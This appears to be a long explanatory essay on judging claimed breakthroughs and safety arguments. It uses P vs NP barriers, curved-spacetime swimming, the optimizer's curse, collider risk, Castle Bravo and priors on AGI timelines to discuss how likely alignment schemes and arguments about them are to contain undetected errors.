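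The good question is about a claimed proof that P differs from NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A very large Sudoku may take a long time to fill in, but checking a completed grid is fast. Most computer scientists think some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson's *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP* lists relativization among the barriers to a proof.

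An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain type in one step. A proof about computers *relativizes* if it remains valid when every computer in it can consult the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Many standard proofs relativize, often because they have one computer simulate another step by step, which works just as well if both can consult the oracle.

In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that P equals NP with one oracle and differs from NP with another. The oracle that makes them equal solves any problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation would take. A computer that can consult it finds solutions as easily as it checks them.

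The oracle that separates them has a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s, and a program can query it to check whether a given string is on the list. Consider the problem of deciding whether the list contains any string of length n. The problem is in NP because a program that is given such a string can confirm with one query that it's on the list. Otherwise, the program has to search. There are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100, and a program limited to n³ steps can check at most a million of them.

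Baker, Gill and Solovay took the fast programs one at a time and built the list so that each program would fail at some length. The oracle answered no to each new query. If the program then reported that the list had no string of that length, they added one that it had not queried. If it reported that there was such a string, they left that length empty.

A relativizing proof that P differs from NP would still be valid with the oracle that makes them equal, which is impossible. A correct proof must therefore contain a step that fails when the computers have that oracle. It is fair to ask which step of a proposed proof does not relativize, and there may be a good answer, because mathematicians have proved other theorems by methods that do not relativize. The oracles rule out only a large family of methods for proving that P differs from NP, whereas the colours of the chessboard show that no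 covering exists.

Some objections to a whole method don't rely on this barrier. In 2010, Vinay Deolalikar claimed to have proved that P differs from NP, partly by studying the solutions of k-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can meet a list of conditions, each involving k of them. Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* gives two reasons for the consensus that the proof was fatally flawed. One is that the structure of the set of solutions is not enough to separate k-SAT from much easier problems, which would be an objection to any proof that relied on this structure alone. The other, which applied only to Deolalikar's paper, is that Neil Immerman had found critical errors in a different part of the argument.

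Warning signs about authors are weaker than either. One sign in Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* is that the authors did not use TeX, the typesetting program most mathematicians prefer. He warns that a paper that fails some of his tests may be right and one that passes all of them may be wrong, so someone may still have to read it. In *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*, Allender (2025) writes that as editor of a journal on the theory of computation, he had trouble finding referees for papers that claimed to settle P vs NP, and often read them himself. He was writing after another journal, *Frontiers of Computer Science*, had published an incorrect proof.

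### Monkeys and non-monkeys

cousin_it's test has a loophole. He gave "there's no bell on the cat" as an example of an invariant, and another commenter asked what would stop a critic from taking any problem and declaring its "invariant" to be that nobody has solved it yet.

The objection is correct, and the chessboard suggests how to meet it. "Some square is still uncovered" is also true after every legal move on the cut board, but we can't know this by looking at one move. To prove it, we need the colours. We can see that a domino covers one square of each colour without knowing whether the board can be covered. But to check whether a step of the mice's plan preserves "there is no bell on the cat", we have to decide whether that step would get the bell on, which is what we wanted to know. The old mouse's figures for the cat's speed are more useful, because the mice can check them without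 knowing whether the plan would work.

Yudkowsky himself warns against demanding too simple an argument. In the 1925 Scopes trial, Tennessee prosecuted a teacher for teaching human evolution. Yudkowsky imagines the prosecution asking when a monkey gave birth to a non-monkey, and dismissing any answer about many small changes as too complicated to trust.

This question sounds like the one Mr. L. couldn't answer. The argument that all of a monkey's descendants are monkeys, because every child of a monkey is a monkey, has a faulty premise, though its logic is as good as it was for dominoes. Our ancestors' brains grew from roughly 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over about three million years. With 20 years to a generation, they grew by an average of 0.006 cubic centimetres in each of 150,000 generations, far less than the usual difference between siblings. Parent and child always look like the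 same kind of animal, but these tiny differences add up to 900 cubic centimetres.

In a reactionless drive, every pair of parts contributes exactly zero net thrust, so the total is zero however many parts there are. If a critic shows only that each step of a design contributes very little, the total could still be large, because small contributions can add up. The critic also needs an upper bound on the total that falls short of the goal.

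One commenter suggested asking the prosecution to define a monkey. If the definition allows for animals that are partly monkey and partly human, a parent may never have had a child of a completely different kind. If it draws a sharp line, such as the presence of a particular gene, then some child did cross that line, and that birth is the answer to the question. Another commenter replied that this works by asking for rigour and has little to do with invariants. The complaint is reasonable, but the definition does turn a vague rule into one that someone can check step by step.

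### Swimming through curved space

A law can hold exactly for every part of a system and still fail to give the expected conclusion about the whole. To show that a closed body cannot move itself, we show that its total momentum stays at zero and then infer that its centre of mass stays where it is. That inference is sound in flat space, because the velocity of the centre of mass is the total momentum divided by the total mass, but it can fail in curved space.

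Jack Wisdom, a planetary scientist at MIT, argued in *Swimming in Space-Time* (2002) that a body in curved spacetime could move by changing its shape in a repeating cycle, without thrust or external forces. Physics Today's *The Force Need Not Be With You* (2003) explains the idea with two small discs that lie one on top of the other on the equator of a sphere, free to slide over its surface. They go through four steps:

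1. The discs rotate in place through the same angle θ, in opposite directions.
2. One disc moves north and the other south, each through an angle φ.
3. The discs undo their rotations.
4. They return to the equator.

In the first step, the discs' angular momenta cancel. In the third step, the discs are on different parts of the sphere, so their axes point in different directions and their spins leave a small angular momentum about the line through the poles. The total angular momentum has to stay at zero, so both discs drift west while they turn. They return to the equator with their original orientation, but west of where they began.

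We can work out how far they drift. For small angles and discs of mass m and radius r, undoing the rotations contributes mr²θφ about the polar line, where we have multiplied angular momentum by time. A drift of both discs through an angle ψ on a sphere of radius R contributes 2mR²ψ in the opposite direction. Setting these equal gives Wisdom's formula:

ψ = ½ (r/R)² θφ

Discs of radius 10 cm on a sphere of radius 1 metre, turning and moving through 0.2 radians (about 11°), would drift 0.2 mm per cycle, however fast they completed it. As the sphere gets larger and its surface flatter, ψ falls towards zero. No step violates a conservation law.

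Avron and Kenneth, in *Swimming in curved space or The Baron and the cat*, compare this to a falling cat, which can turn over in mid-air by changing shape while its angular momentum stays at zero. In flat space a body can turn itself this way but cannot shift its position, so Baron Munchausen must have been lying when he said he had pulled himself out of a swamp. In curved space a body can shift its position, by an amount proportional to the curvature.

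Results for a sphere do not automatically carry over to the spacetime around a planet. Wisdom calculated that a tripod with one-metre legs, falling near the Earth's surface, could shift itself by about 10⁻²³ metres per cycle. Geoffrey Landis objected that bodies can already change their orbits in Newtonian physics by working against differences in gravity. Wisdom (2003) agreed in *Moving Through Curved Spacetime*, but said this effect was separate from swimming, which depends on curvature.

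Andrade e Silva, Matsas and Vanzella (2016) later made a more damaging criticism in *Rescuing the concept of swimming in curved spacetime*. They applied Wisdom's method to de Sitter spacetime, which is curved equally everywhere, and it again predicted that the tripod would swim. But de Sitter spacetime has so many symmetries, each with its own conservation law, that no net force or torque can push a free body off its natural path. The prediction had to be false, so the method was unreliable. They rejected the calculation by showing that its result was impossible, much as Yudkowsky rejects Mr. L's spreadsheet.

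They then recalculated the effect with equations that build in conservation of energy and momentum. Swimming turned out to be possible after all, and in some curved spaces a body's centre of mass can move while its total momentum stays at zero. But the effect for Wisdom's falling tripod was roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per cycle, about ten million times smaller than he had calculated.

Mendes and Poisson (2017), in *Swimming in spacetime*, calculated the tripod's motion as seen by an observer falling beside it. They found a drift that agreed with Wisdom's prediction, though the result depended on how they defined the tripod's centre of mass. They also cautioned that their method might not describe a body driven by internal forces alone, because for some cycles it lets a body at rest set itself moving even without gravity. Andrade e Silva (2022), in *General theory of swimming in curved spacetime*,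 confirmed that the effect can occur, but found that it depends on the speed of the strokes except in special circumstances.

Wisdom could explain briefly why the usual argument did not apply to his swimmer. In curved space, a body can change position even when its total momentum is zero. Mr. L had no such answer, and he could not have used curvature to build a useful engine. At 10⁻³⁰ metres per cycle and one cycle per second, a tripod that had been swimming since the Big Bang would have moved about 4 × 10⁻¹³ metres, less than a hundredth of the width of an atom.

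## Undetected errors in a proposal and in the case against it

An invariant can show that a design contains a mistake even if nobody can find it. Most proposals don't conflict with anything as well established as conservation of momentum, so we have to estimate how likely they are to contain a mistake nobody has noticed. We have to do the same for the arguments against them.

### Why the best-looking design disappoints

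Suppose an engineer estimates the value of 100 designs, all of which are worth zero. The estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The engineer picks the design with the highest estimate, and on average that estimate is about 2.5 units.

If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a worthless design has a 97.7% chance of getting an estimate below 2 units. The chance that all 100 estimates are below 2 is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The other 90% of the time, at least one worthless design gets an estimate above 2, and the engineer picks the one with the highest estimate.

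Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They calculated that, among three equally good options, the one with the highest estimate looks 0.85 units better than it is, on average. Among ten, it looks 1.54 units better. Choosing the highest estimate creates this bias, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

The options don't have to be equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let F be the favourite, which has the highest estimate, and let B be the option that is truly best. Then

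estimate of F − value of F ≥ estimate of F − value of B ≥ estimate of B − value of B

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than B, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than F. Because the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the favourite's overestimate averages at least zero.

The average overestimate gets closer to zero as the gap between the best option and the others grows. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the 2006 paper put it at 0.22. Tim Nieman, a consultant, then noticed a problem with the figures. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the problem to an error in their simulation and raised the figure to 0.54.

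The remedy is to combine each estimate with what we would have expected before making it. If the true values have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, and the errors have a standard deviation of e, Bayes' theorem gives, for normal distributions,

corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

The engineer's designs are all worth the same, so s is 0 and every corrected estimate is 0. If their values had varied around zero with a standard deviation of one unit, the fraction would be ½. The favourite of 100 designs would then have an average estimated value of 3.5 units and an average true value of 1.8. It would be worth less than estimated but much more than a design picked at random, so the engineer should lower the estimate without rejecting the design.

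The correction can change the ranking of the estimates only if some are more uncertain than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post about the effect, imagined ten boxes of gold coins with a count written on each. One count, of 50, was exact. The other nine could be wrong by about 20 coins either way, and the highest of them was 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box with the highest count would have got five fewer coins than the exactly counted box held.

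Yudkowsky argues in *Cat-Belling Problems* that the curse gets worse as the candidates get more complicated. Larger errors raise the favourite's estimated value but lower its true value, on average. Suppose that each estimate adds up 25 quantities, each with an independent error of one unit. The sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the total has an error of five units. If the designs' true values still vary by one unit, the favourite of 100 has an average estimate of 12.8 units but an average true value of only 0.5.

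The same thing can happen to an inventor who works on one design at a time. Suppose each worthless version has a 5% chance of passing the inventor's own check, and the inventor keeps revising until one passes. The chance that a worthless version passes within 20 attempts is 64%. Yudkowsky suspects that the inventor of the reactionless drive did this, adding complications until he could no longer see why it would fail.

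Yudkowsky accepts that complicated designs can succeed. Many nuclear reactors are complicated and have not melted down, which he attributes to a process that can evaluate complicated things with very little error. When e in the formula is small, the fraction is close to 1 and the favourite is about as good as it looks. How much the curse counts against an alignment scheme therefore depends on how accurately anyone can judge the scheme before the first critical try. Yudkowsky also warns in a footnote that people can overuse the point as an "invincible argument" against any slightly complicated scheme.

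### When reviewers find nothing

Supporters of a design may reply that experts have reviewed it and found no flaw. The value of this evidence depends on how often those experts would have caught a flaw if there had been one.

Suppose we give a design a 5% chance of being sound, and three reviewers each catch a real flaw half the time and never report a false one. A sound design always passes all three reviews. If the reviewers miss flaws independently, a flawed design passes all three with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Three clean reviews therefore have a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds that the design is sound from 1:19 to 8:19, or from 5% to about 30%.

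If all three reviewers have the same blind spots, they either all catch a flaw or all miss it. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, so our credence rises to about 10%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spots would not raise it further.

Most groups of reviewers are somewhere in between. Suppose one flawed design in five has a flaw that nobody in the field would notice. A flawed design then passes at least a fifth of the time, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 5 and our credence can't exceed 21%, however many people in that field review it. To go higher, we would need a reviewer from outside the field or a different kind of test.

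Shared blind spots can last a long time. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions that biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years. It also describes a bug in the standard Java code for finding an item in a sorted list, which went unnoticed for nine years because it showed up only in very large lists. Successful searches of short lists could not reveal the bug, just as more reviews cannot reveal an error if every reviewer has the same blind spot.

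Reviewers also catch fewer flaws in a design that is hard to follow, so passing review is weaker evidence that the design is sound. If each of three independent reviewers has only a 10% chance of catching a flaw, three clean reviews raise our credence in the design from 5% to less than 7%.

### How sure one argument can make us

Suppose a critic has an argument that an alignment scheme has a 99.99% chance of failing. It doesn't follow that we should be 99.99% sure it will fail. The figure assumes that the argument is sound, and the critic may have missed something.

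Ord and colleagues, who were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote about the opposite case, in which experts calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. But their formula works for any event X and any argument A:

P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A unsound) × P(A unsound)

Suppose the critic's argument has a 90% chance of being sound, and we would give the scheme a 60% chance of failing if it weren't. The probability of failure is then

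0.9999 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.96

We should be about 96% sure that the scheme will fail. Even an argument that put the chance of failure at 100% would leave us at 96%, because there is a 4% chance that the argument is unsound and the scheme works. Improving the argument's figure from 99.99% to 99.9999% therefore makes almost no difference. If checking made us 99% sure that the argument is sound, we could be 99.6% sure that the scheme will fail.

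The 60% in this calculation is the probability of failure we would assign if we learned that the argument was unsound. It is above zero because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who expected most untested schemes to fail might use 95% instead and end up 99.5% sure of failure, while someone who would otherwise be optimistic might use 20% and end up 92% sure.

The effect is proportionally much larger when an argument gives a tiny probability. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and if the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening, the real probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is unsound.

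To show that a one in a thousand chance of an argument being unsound is reasonable, Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. Scientists retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. By one statistical estimate, the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, and audits of spreadsheets in real use have found errors in around 88% of them.

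Many of these errors would not change the conclusion. The ones in the two journals were mostly slips in rounding or copying, and Smith and Winkler's faulty simulation gave wrong figures for a real effect. The formula requires the rate of errors serious enough to undermine an argument, which is lower than the overall rate and harder to measure. Retraction counts, however, include only the serious errors that somebody has noticed.

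An argument can also fail because its theory or model is wrong, even if the arithmetic is perfect. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. Rechecking his calculations would not have revealed the problem. Arguments about superintelligence mostly contain little arithmetic, so errors in the theory or model are the greater worry. Error rates for drug doses or spreadsheets are little help in estimating how common such errors are.

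### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Before physicists switched on two particle colliders, some people worried that the collisions might create something that would destroy the planet. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State began operating in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008. One possible danger was a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself.

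The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays constantly hit the Moon and other bodies, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and those bodies still exist. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass through the Moon without reacting, whereas one made by a head-on collision in a collider could be slow enough to stay on Earth.

Dar and colleagues dealt with this difficulty in a 1999 analysis that formed a key part of RHIC's safety report. They considered strangelets made when cosmic rays collide with each other in space. The galaxy's magnetic fields would slow these strangelets, and forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would destroy the stars, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how many dangerous strangelets there can be. They put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

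Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in this argument. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk the analysis reported. The extra risk of disaster would be that 0.3% multiplied by the chance of a disaster if the argument is wrong, which nobody knows.

RHIC's safety case did have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, any observer would be on a planet that had escaped them. When they corrected for this, they found a risk below one in a trillion per year. This was even lower than the original figure, so correcting a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

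By the time the LHC was ready, most of the concern was about microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano analysed these in 2008 and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. That might fairly describe what the physics implies if the argument is sound, but it can't be a reasonable credence, because nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

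Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at the LHC would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society were willing to accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the probability of disaster if the argument was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overconfident to claim such a low figure without a separate argument for it. They wanted further analysis before the LHC started, but expected it to start without any.

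Their conclusion depends heavily on this last probability. A physicist could reply that most errors in the safety argument would leave it roughly right, as the error in RHIC's safety case did, and that no established theory predicts a disaster. That reply may well be correct, but it is an additional argument that the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure can't replace.

### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo bomb test, which released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, is a standard example of a careful calculation that left something out. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the area of the fallout at 7,000 square miles.

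The usual explanation is that the calculation omitted a reaction that supplied much of the explosion's energy. The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers supposedly expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can also split lithium-7, into helium, tritium and another neutron, which can then produce more tritium from lithium-6. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also gives the fuel as the cause, and Ord and colleagues say that lithium-7 contributed most of the energy.

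This explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024) call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Both work at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. They recalculated the explosion with the laboratory's modern computer codes and found that reactions with lithium-7 did not contribute much to it. Because this contradicted what nearly everyone believed, they asked the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to check the result with its own codes, and Livermore got similar results.

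The designers knew very little about the lithium-7 reaction, which made the story easy to believe, but that doesn't show that the reaction caused the extra yield. On the day of the test, a physics journal published an estimate of 50 millibarns for the cross-section of one version of the reaction. By July, Los Alamos had estimated 325 millibarns for the production of tritium from lithium-7, close to the modern value. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, and think that the real reason may never be fully understood. Their article reports the new results without showing the calculations, so Livermore's check is an important reason to trust them.

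Castle Bravo therefore illustrates two undetected errors. The designers made one in 1954, and the people who explained it made another, which survived for decades in popular histories and in Los Alamos's own documents. Ord and colleagues' explanation of the test was probably mistaken, but they were right about the broader point that experts with every reason to be careful got the yield badly wrong. An unsound argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and the formula has to allow for that.

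Such errors can make a bomb either more or less powerful than expected. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that Castle Romeo, in the same series of tests, released 11 megatons, three times its predicted yield. But the designers of another device, Castle Koon, expected about 1 megaton and got 0.11. Someone who knew only that the calculations might be wrong could not have said whether a given bomb's yield would be higher or lower than predicted.

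### "There may be a mistake in your argument"

The possibility of a mistake is a good reason not to be 99.99% sure of something based on one argument. It doesn't help us choose between two opposing arguments, because either may contain a mistake.

Suppose a supporter of the alignment scheme also has an argument that gives the scheme a 99.99% chance of success. This argument has a 90% chance of being sound, and the supporter would give the scheme a 40% chance of success if the argument were unsound. By the same formula, the supporter should be 94% sure that the scheme will succeed, while the critic is 96% sure that it will fail. They still disagree almost completely, even though both have allowed for mistakes in their own arguments.

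To make progress, they would have to look for reasons to think one argument is more likely to be mistaken than the other. One argument may have more steps, or fewer people may have checked it. It may also be the most convincing of many that its author considered, in which case the optimizer's curse applies. The curse can affect a critic as easily as an inventor, since someone who thinks of 50 objections to a scheme and repeats the one that seems strongest will probably overrate it.

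Yudkowsky complained in the footnote to *Cat-Belling Problems* about one-sided doubt among effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He wrote that many of those who donated to mosquito-net charities were convinced that any more complicated plan, such as doing something about superintelligence, must contain an error that invalidated it.

When a reader objected to the footnote's snarky tone, Yudkowsky replied that he respected the people who had quietly bought nets and saved some children. He said he was rolling his eyes at those who kept asking whether his argument contained a mistake, and he asked whether their own arguments might contain one.

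The evidence that mosquito nets save lives comes from field trials, so it is less likely to be badly wrong than a forecast about superintelligence. But to conclude that nets are a better use of money than work on AI, a donor must also believe that the danger from AI is small or that donations can't reduce it, and trials of mosquito nets can't support either claim. A donor can also give to both causes without settling the matter. Another reader said that for many years he had given half his charity budget to GiveWell, which recommends charities after studying the evidence for them, and half to MIRI.

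The same discussion turned up a mistake in one of Yudkowsky's own arguments. He had written that an earlier essay gave almost entirely correct reasons for rejecting a forecast that AI would reach human-level ability around 2050. A reader agreed that 2050 now looked too late, but quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky said he mostly suspected that scaled-up models like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Such models have since gone far beyond that level. Yudkowsky seems to have been right to reject the forecast but wrong about one of his reasons, though one case is little evidence of how often his arguments fail.

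Another worry about appeals to fallibility is that they might forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that the two possibilities cancel out, because *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection to taking AI risk seriously and calls it irrelevant, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

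Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. In their example, they revise a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that this revision is wrong, the remaining 10% chance that it is right makes the risk about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### When a second argument helps

An argument with more steps is more likely to contain an error, but a separate argument for the same conclusion makes an error less damaging, because the conclusion is well supported if either argument is sound.

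Suppose the critic finds a second argument, also 90% likely to be sound, that the scheme has a 99.99% chance of failing. If errors in the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If we would still give the scheme a 60% chance of failing in that case, our credence in failure rises from 96% to 99.6%. A third such argument would raise it to 99.95%. To reach 99.6% with only one argument, the critic would have to make it 99% likely to be sound, which may be much harder than finding a second one.

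Giddings and Mangano argued that, according to several different physical theories, any black hole the LHC made would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, they argued, cosmic rays must already be making stable black holes. These would mostly carry an electric charge, which would make them slow down and stop inside the Earth. The Earth has survived, so stable black holes could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their charge, and a black hole that couldn't evaporate probably couldn't do that either. In case that was wrong too, they calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. In some versions of the physics, it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

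Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each part covers the possibility that the earlier ones are wrong. But the parts are not fully independent, because the same two people wrote them all and may have made the same kind of mistake more than once. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" to attack a safety assessment.

Arguments that share a premise help much less. Suppose all of the critic's arguments assume that a superintelligence would have a certain kind of goal, and there is a 5% chance that this is false. If it is, all the arguments are unsound. However many such arguments the critic adds, our credence in failure can't go above 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 98%. Someone who wants to be surer can test the shared premise or look for an argument that doesn't need it.

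## What a run of failures says about the next attempt

A critic who finds no flaw in a plan may still point out that every earlier plan of its kind failed. How much those failures count against the new plan depends on how likely success seemed before anyone tried, and on whether the failures had a common cause.

### The rule of succession

Suppose every attempt at something has the same probability p of succeeding, and we know nothing about p except that it lies between 0 and 1. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the chance that the next attempt will succeed. We can get his answer without calculus by imagining darts thrown at random at a line from 0 to 1. We throw one dart and let p be the point where it lands. Then we throw another dart for each attempt, and count the attempt as a success if its dart lands to the left of the first, which happens with probability p.

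If n attempts have all failed, the first dart is the leftmost of n + 1. As long as we don't know exactly where the darts landed, the next one is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 2 gaps between and beside them. Only the gap on the far left counts as a success, so

P(next attempt succeeds | n failures) = 1 / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession for a run of failures. It gives 1/3 after one failure and 1/22, or 4.5%, after twenty.

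The rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely. This prior gives the first attempt at anything a 50% chance of success, and only a 1 in 10,000 chance that p is below 1 in 10,000. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* recommends spreading credence more evenly over orders of magnitude in the odds when one is radically uncertain.

A beta distribution lets us start from a different opinion. Its density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and it behaves as though we had already seen a successes and b failures. After n real failures, the chance for the next attempt is

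a / (a + b + n)

With a = b = 1, this is Laplace's rule. If we keep one imaginary success and vary the number of imaginary failures, we get the following chances for the next attempt.

| Chance given to the first attempt | After 5 failures | After 64 failures | After 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/7 | 1/66 | 1/1,002 |
| 1/100 | 1/105 | 1/164 | 1/1,100 |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,005 | 1/1,064 | 1/2,000 |

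After five failures, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 140, almost entirely because of the prior. The factor falls to two after a thousand failures.

The figure of 64 failures comes from Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which forecasts when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson counted each year from 1956, when the field began, to 2020 as a failed attempt. By Laplace's rule, the chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But by the same rule, researchers in 1956 would have had a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years, or 99% if each month counted as an attempt.

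Davidson therefore chose a lower chance for the first year, based on how long other ambitious technologies and mathematical problems had taken. He favoured 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting from 1/50 gives 12%, and starting from 1/3,000 gives about 0.5%. The 64 failures reduce 1/300 only to 1/364, so anyone who arrived at a very low figure must have thought AGI extremely hard before counting any failures. This point about the prior holds even though the forecast is now old and deliberately ignored how close AI systems had come to AGI.

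A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's method, objected that a "first trial" isn't a clear-cut event and can't have a sensible probability. The method partly avoids this problem. If we set the chance of success over the first 20 years at 10%, for instance, it makes almost no difference whether we then count trials in years or months. But someone still has to choose the 10%, and Davidson called all his evidence for such choices fairly weak.

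### When one obstacle would defeat every attempt

A beta prior gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. To allow for it, suppose there is a probability q that a common obstacle would defeat every attempt, and that otherwise each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. By Bayes' theorem, after n failures

new q = q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)ⁿ)

and the next attempt succeeds with probability (1 − new q) × p.

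Suppose there is a probability q = 0.2 that a common obstacle makes every attempt fail, and that without one, each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.1. The first attempt then has an 8% chance of success. If there is no obstacle, twenty attempts all fail with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Twenty failures are therefore about 8 times as likely if the obstacle exists. Seeing them raises the probability of an obstacle from 20% to about 67% and lowers the next attempt's chance of success to about 3%.

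The chance that at least one of fifty further attempts succeeds is 33%, because all fifty will fail if the obstacle exists, and at least one will almost certainly succeed if it doesn't. Treating the attempts as independent 3% chances would wrongly give 81%.

Failures are strong evidence of an obstacle only if success was reasonably likely without one. If p is 0.01 instead of 0.1, twenty failures raise q only from 20% to 23%. Davidson gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible. If we combine that with his 1/300 chance of success in the first year, 64 years of failure raise the weight only to about 12%.

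### How many attempts a set of attempts is worth

Suppose that the twenty attempts used only three designs, and that copies of a design always succeed or fail together. If there is no common obstacle, all twenty now fail with probability 0.9³, or 73%, which is the same as for three independent attempts. The *effective number of attempts*, m, is the number of independent attempts that would be equally strong evidence:

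(1 − p)ᵐ = P(all the attempts fail | no common obstacle)

Here m is 3. The failures raise q only to 26%, and the chance for the next attempt is still about 7%.

That 7% applies to a new design. A twenty-first attempt that copied one of the three old designs would certainly fail. When past attempts are similar, they are therefore weaker evidence about a new approach and stronger evidence about the old ones.

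In most sets of attempts, the attempts are only partly alike. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives the example of a sick patient whose test wrongly comes back negative. A second test of the same kind will probably give the same wrong result, so doctors learn more from a different kind of test.

The same essay warns against double-counting successes. If a theory of AI did not predict that developers could control GPT-4's behaviour by training it on human ratings, that failure counts against the theory. But once this technique had worked, other ways of steering the same model were likely to work too, so each new paper reporting such a success adds little evidence against the theory.

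### What a count of failures leaves out

Knowing why attempts failed can matter more than knowing how many did. The deaths in *Cat-Belling Problems*, for instance, make it almost certain that another attempt on a waking cat would fail, but they are little evidence about an attempt on a sleeping one.

Some attempts fail before they reach the obstacle in question. In a written debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks Yudkowsky is too confident, Yudkowsky discusses what he calls the "Law of Earlier Failure", the idea that projects usually fail at some boring point before the interesting difficulty. His example is a company that wants to scale its app to a million users but can't hire enough programmers to build it. The company's failure is no evidence about whether the app would have scaled. Similarly, if twenty mice failed because they never found a bell, we would learn nothing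 about how fast the cat is.

If attempts improve, the next one can have a better chance than the first, even though every attempt so far has failed. Suppose that, without a common obstacle, the first attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the second 2%, and so on up to 20% for the twentieth. If q starts at 20%, twenty failures raise it to about 71%, slightly more than in the earlier example. But the twenty-first attempt would have a 21% chance without the obstacle, so its overall chance is about 6%, compared with 0.8% for the first.

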